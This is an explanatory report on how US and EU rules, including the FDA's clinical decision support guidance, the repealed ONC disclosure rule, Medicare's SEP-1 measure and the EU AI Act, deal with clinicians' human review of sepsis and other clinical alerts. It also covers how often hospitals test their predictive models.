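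Neither Sendak et al. nor Escobar et al. report turnover among the reviewing nurses. Kaiser has kept the role filled for years, but that could be because nurses like the work or because a large employer can keep replacing those who leave.

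## What do the rules ask of hospitals, vendors and the clinicians who check alerts?

Duke's weekly reports didn't include a count of the patients who developed sepsis after a doctor had dismissed the warning, and none of the main US rules on clinical software would have required one. The rules mostly address whether a clinician is in a position to check the software, and don't require evidence that the checking works.

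| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | What it asks about the human check |
|---|---|---|
| US test for when software is a medical device | In force since 2016; regulators revised their guidance in January 2026 | To escape device regulation, software must be intended to let a clinician review the basis of its advice |
| US disclosure rule for predictive tools | In force until December 28, 2026, then repealed | Nothing directly; vendors must describe the tool |
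| Medicare's SEP-1 measure | In force | Nothing; it counts treatment steps |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law since 2024, but not yet binding for AI in medical devices | People must be able to understand, disregard and stop the system |

### When is an alert a medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. Congress exempted part of clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

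1. It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or gives recommendations about them.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

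Most of the alerts that clinicians override are exempt. The FDA's examples of software that isn't a device include warnings about drug interactions, drug allergies and duplicate orders, and reminders about vaccines and screening, provided that they also meet the fourth condition.

The examples of devices in the FDA's guidance include software that analyzes a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a clinician. That description fits the Epic Sepsis Model and most of the other systems that hospitals use to warn of sepsis. The guidance is not legally binding, though the law it interprets is, so a sepsis model can match the example without having gone through FDA review.

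To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that vendors describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they developed the algorithm, what data they used and how well the algorithm performed in testing. The software should also show the clinician relevant facts about the patient and point out any missing data. A vendor can choose another approach if it lets the clinician review the basis for the advice.

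### Urgent warnings in the 2022 and 2026 guidance

The FDA also treated sepsis alerts as devices in its 2022 guidance, but its reasoning has since changed. According to the National Law Review, the 2022 guidance indicated that software for time-critical decisions would automatically fail the third condition because it did more than support a decision. On January 6, 2026, the FDA removed most of that language and put more weight on the fourth condition. The National Law Review pointed out a leftover reference under the third condition and said it might be an oversight. On January 29, the FDA reissued the guidance with a reference to time-critical decisions deleted.

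The FDA's new reasoning, in its 2026 guidance, is that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth condition because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for the recommendation. For example, a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can avoid the FDA's oversight, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

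Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation". They point out that the agency made the changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. The law firm Covington sees less change, noting in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that many existing policies remain. That seems right for sepsis alerts, which were devices before the revision and still are.

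### What the device test assumes about attention

The FDA is mainly concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Its guidance describes two errors, following bad advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency expects both to be more common in urgent situations. The concern is sensible, since clinicians at Johns Hopkins confirmed many alerts for patients who didn't go on to meet the sepsis criteria.

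But alert fatigue is nearly the opposite problem. A doctor who dismisses every drug alert unread is not relying on the software at all, so the fourth condition doesn't protect against that mistake. The condition also concerns what the vendor intends the software to make possible, so the software can still qualify if the explanation is one click away and nobody ever clicks.

The FDA's assumption about time is also doubtful for the exempt alerts. Its examples of software that meets the fourth condition describe a clinician who is "expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence behind a recommendation. A specialist choosing among treatments for kidney failure may have both. But at the large health system described earlier, clinicians spent an average of about five seconds on each interruptive alert. That may be enough for a doctor who knows that the patient has taken codeine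 many times, but it isn't long enough to examine where an unfamiliar warning came from.

Some hospitals have made time for review where the FDA assumes there is none. Kaiser's model predicts deterioration over the next 12 hours, and a remote nurse reads the chart before anyone acts. The FDA still lists software that alerts clinicians to a deteriorating patient as a device, partly because it supports urgent decisions. The test depends on how the software is meant to be used, so a hospital can't change the software's status just by hiring more reviewers. This is probably wise, because the same product may go to a hospital with no reviewers.

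In the guidance, the FDA comes closest to asking for evidence when it says that developers may, in some cases, need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth condition. It also recommends putting the most useful information first to avoid information overload, but this advice is about how software explains a recommendation, not how many alerts a doctor gets in a shift.

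The guidance doesn't cover what the maker of a sepsis alert must prove once the software counts as a device. FDA review can include tests of whether users understand a product, but these usually take place before sale and in simulated conditions. Such a test could reveal a confusing screen, but not whether nurses on a busy ward will still be reading the alerts a year later, when most have turned out to be false.

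### The disclosure rule and its repeal

A different federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the EHR software that hospitals need to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, certified software that comes with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis score, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these "source attributes" include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Many people call the resulting document a model card. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

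Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model shows why a hospital might want to know how a model was trained and what inputs it uses. Epic trained the model on billing codes and included antibiotic orders among its inputs. A buyer who knew this could have predicted several of the problems that outside researchers later found.

ONC has now repealed these requirements. It originally proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revising seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes only 14 and revises seven, but it still drops the model card requirements. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that ONC removed the duties to display source attributes and keep them up to date, along with the requirement for risk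 management. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, so the old requirements apply until then.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some said the cards' real readers were hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety teams.

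The commenters have the better argument here. A doctor treating a patient has no reason to read about training data, but a committee choosing an alert threshold does. ONC's point about the FDA is stronger for sepsis alerts, which the FDA regards as devices, than for predictive tools outside its oversight. Vendors of those tools still have some reason to publish similar information, because the FDA recommends it as a way to meet the fourth condition.

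Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large health system may manage this easily, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have no one who can interpret the answers.

Even in its most extensive form, the disclosure rule required information about the tool, not about how clinicians responded to it. A hospital could learn a model's sensitivity from the card, but not how often nurses elsewhere had ignored its correct alerts.

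### How many hospitals test their models?

Now that the disclosure rule is gone, more depends on hospitals' own testing. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that about 65% used predictive models. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 61% evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients. The government's analysis of the survey bases these percentages on hospitals that used models. If McDill's figures have the same basis, only about 29% of all hospitals used models and tested them for bias.

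That government analysis, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), suggests that testing is somewhat more common than Nong and colleagues' figures indicate. It separates hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some. Nong and colleagues' figures are close to the share that tested all or most, so they probably leave out hospitals that tested fewer.

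| Hospitals using predictive models | Tested all or most models, 2023 | Tested all or most models, 2024 | Tested at least some, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models, and about 41% of all hospitals both used them and monitored all or most of them after launch. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, yet 18% of respondents at hospitals with predictive models didn't know whether anyone evaluated or monitored the models after launch.

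These are hospitals' own reports, and only about half of those invited in 2024 answered. The questions also concerned the models, so a hospital could truthfully report testing its sepsis model for accuracy and bias without knowing whether its clinicians responded to the alerts.

Hospitals were more likely to test AI models if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Nong and colleagues suggested that other hospitals might skip testing because of cost, a lack of technical staff, or a belief that nobody requires it. Results from other hospitals are a poor substitute for local testing, because version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model needed very different thresholds at different health systems.

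*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 70% of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks in 2025.

### Why SEP-1 favors wide screening

Medicare doesn't require hospitals to use a sepsis model, but its sepsis care measure, SEP-1, affects their payments, which gives them a financial reason to screen widely. The SEP-1 score excludes patients who turn out not to have sepsis, however many false alerts, blood tests or doses of antibiotics they received.

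Suppose a hospital has 100 SEP-1 patients and completes every step for 60 of them. It turns on an alert that leads to complete care for another ten, and its score rises from 60% to 70%. Mass General Brigham found a PPV of 6.8% for SEP-1 cases. At that PPV, an alert that correctly flagged those ten patients would flag about 147 people. Clinicians would spend time on the other 137, and some of them might get antibiotics they didn't need, but flagging them wouldn't change the hospital's score.

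A hospital has its own reasons to avoid false alarms, such as staff time and the cost of tests. But if its managers watch the SEP-1 score more closely than the number of alerts, they will tend to choose a low alert threshold.

### Europe's oversight article and US state laws

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, addresses human oversight much more directly. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

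Some of Duke's nurses lacked authority when they phoned senior doctors, so a hospital that took Article 26 seriously might have organized the role differently. A regulator could also cite the word "effectively" as grounds to ask for evidence. But Article 14 sets no measure of success, such as the share of wrong outputs that overseers should catch. Like the FDA, it mentions overreliance but not fatigue.

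The Act originally applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest. Either way, the duties don't yet bind the makers of sepsis software that counts as a medical device.

Some US states require human review of AI in health care, but these requirements don't necessarily give clinicians a right to override it. Since September 2025, Texas has required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. A California law in force since January 2025 bars health insurers from using AI to deny care as medically unnecessary unless a qualified clinician makes the decision. Neither law gives a hospital nurse the right to refuse a step in a sepsis protocol. Such a right could have helped the nurse in Nevada who objected to fluids for a dialysis patient, but it would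 not help a patient whose nurse had stopped reading the alerts.

### What a test of the human check could look like

Some relevant evidence comes from another setting, a pilot that Medicare is running in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases, according to records described by Nonalgorithmic. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38).

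Those numbers show that the reviewers weren't just clicking through, but someone would have to independently examine a sample of the cases to show that they were right. The records became public only after a lawsuit.

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals keep a similar record of the alerts their staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. For sepsis, a hospital would also need the number missing from Duke's reports, counted, for example, over the 12 hours after each dismissal. Most of this information is already in the EHR. A regulator could ask for it without telling hospitals which model to buy or how to staff the review.
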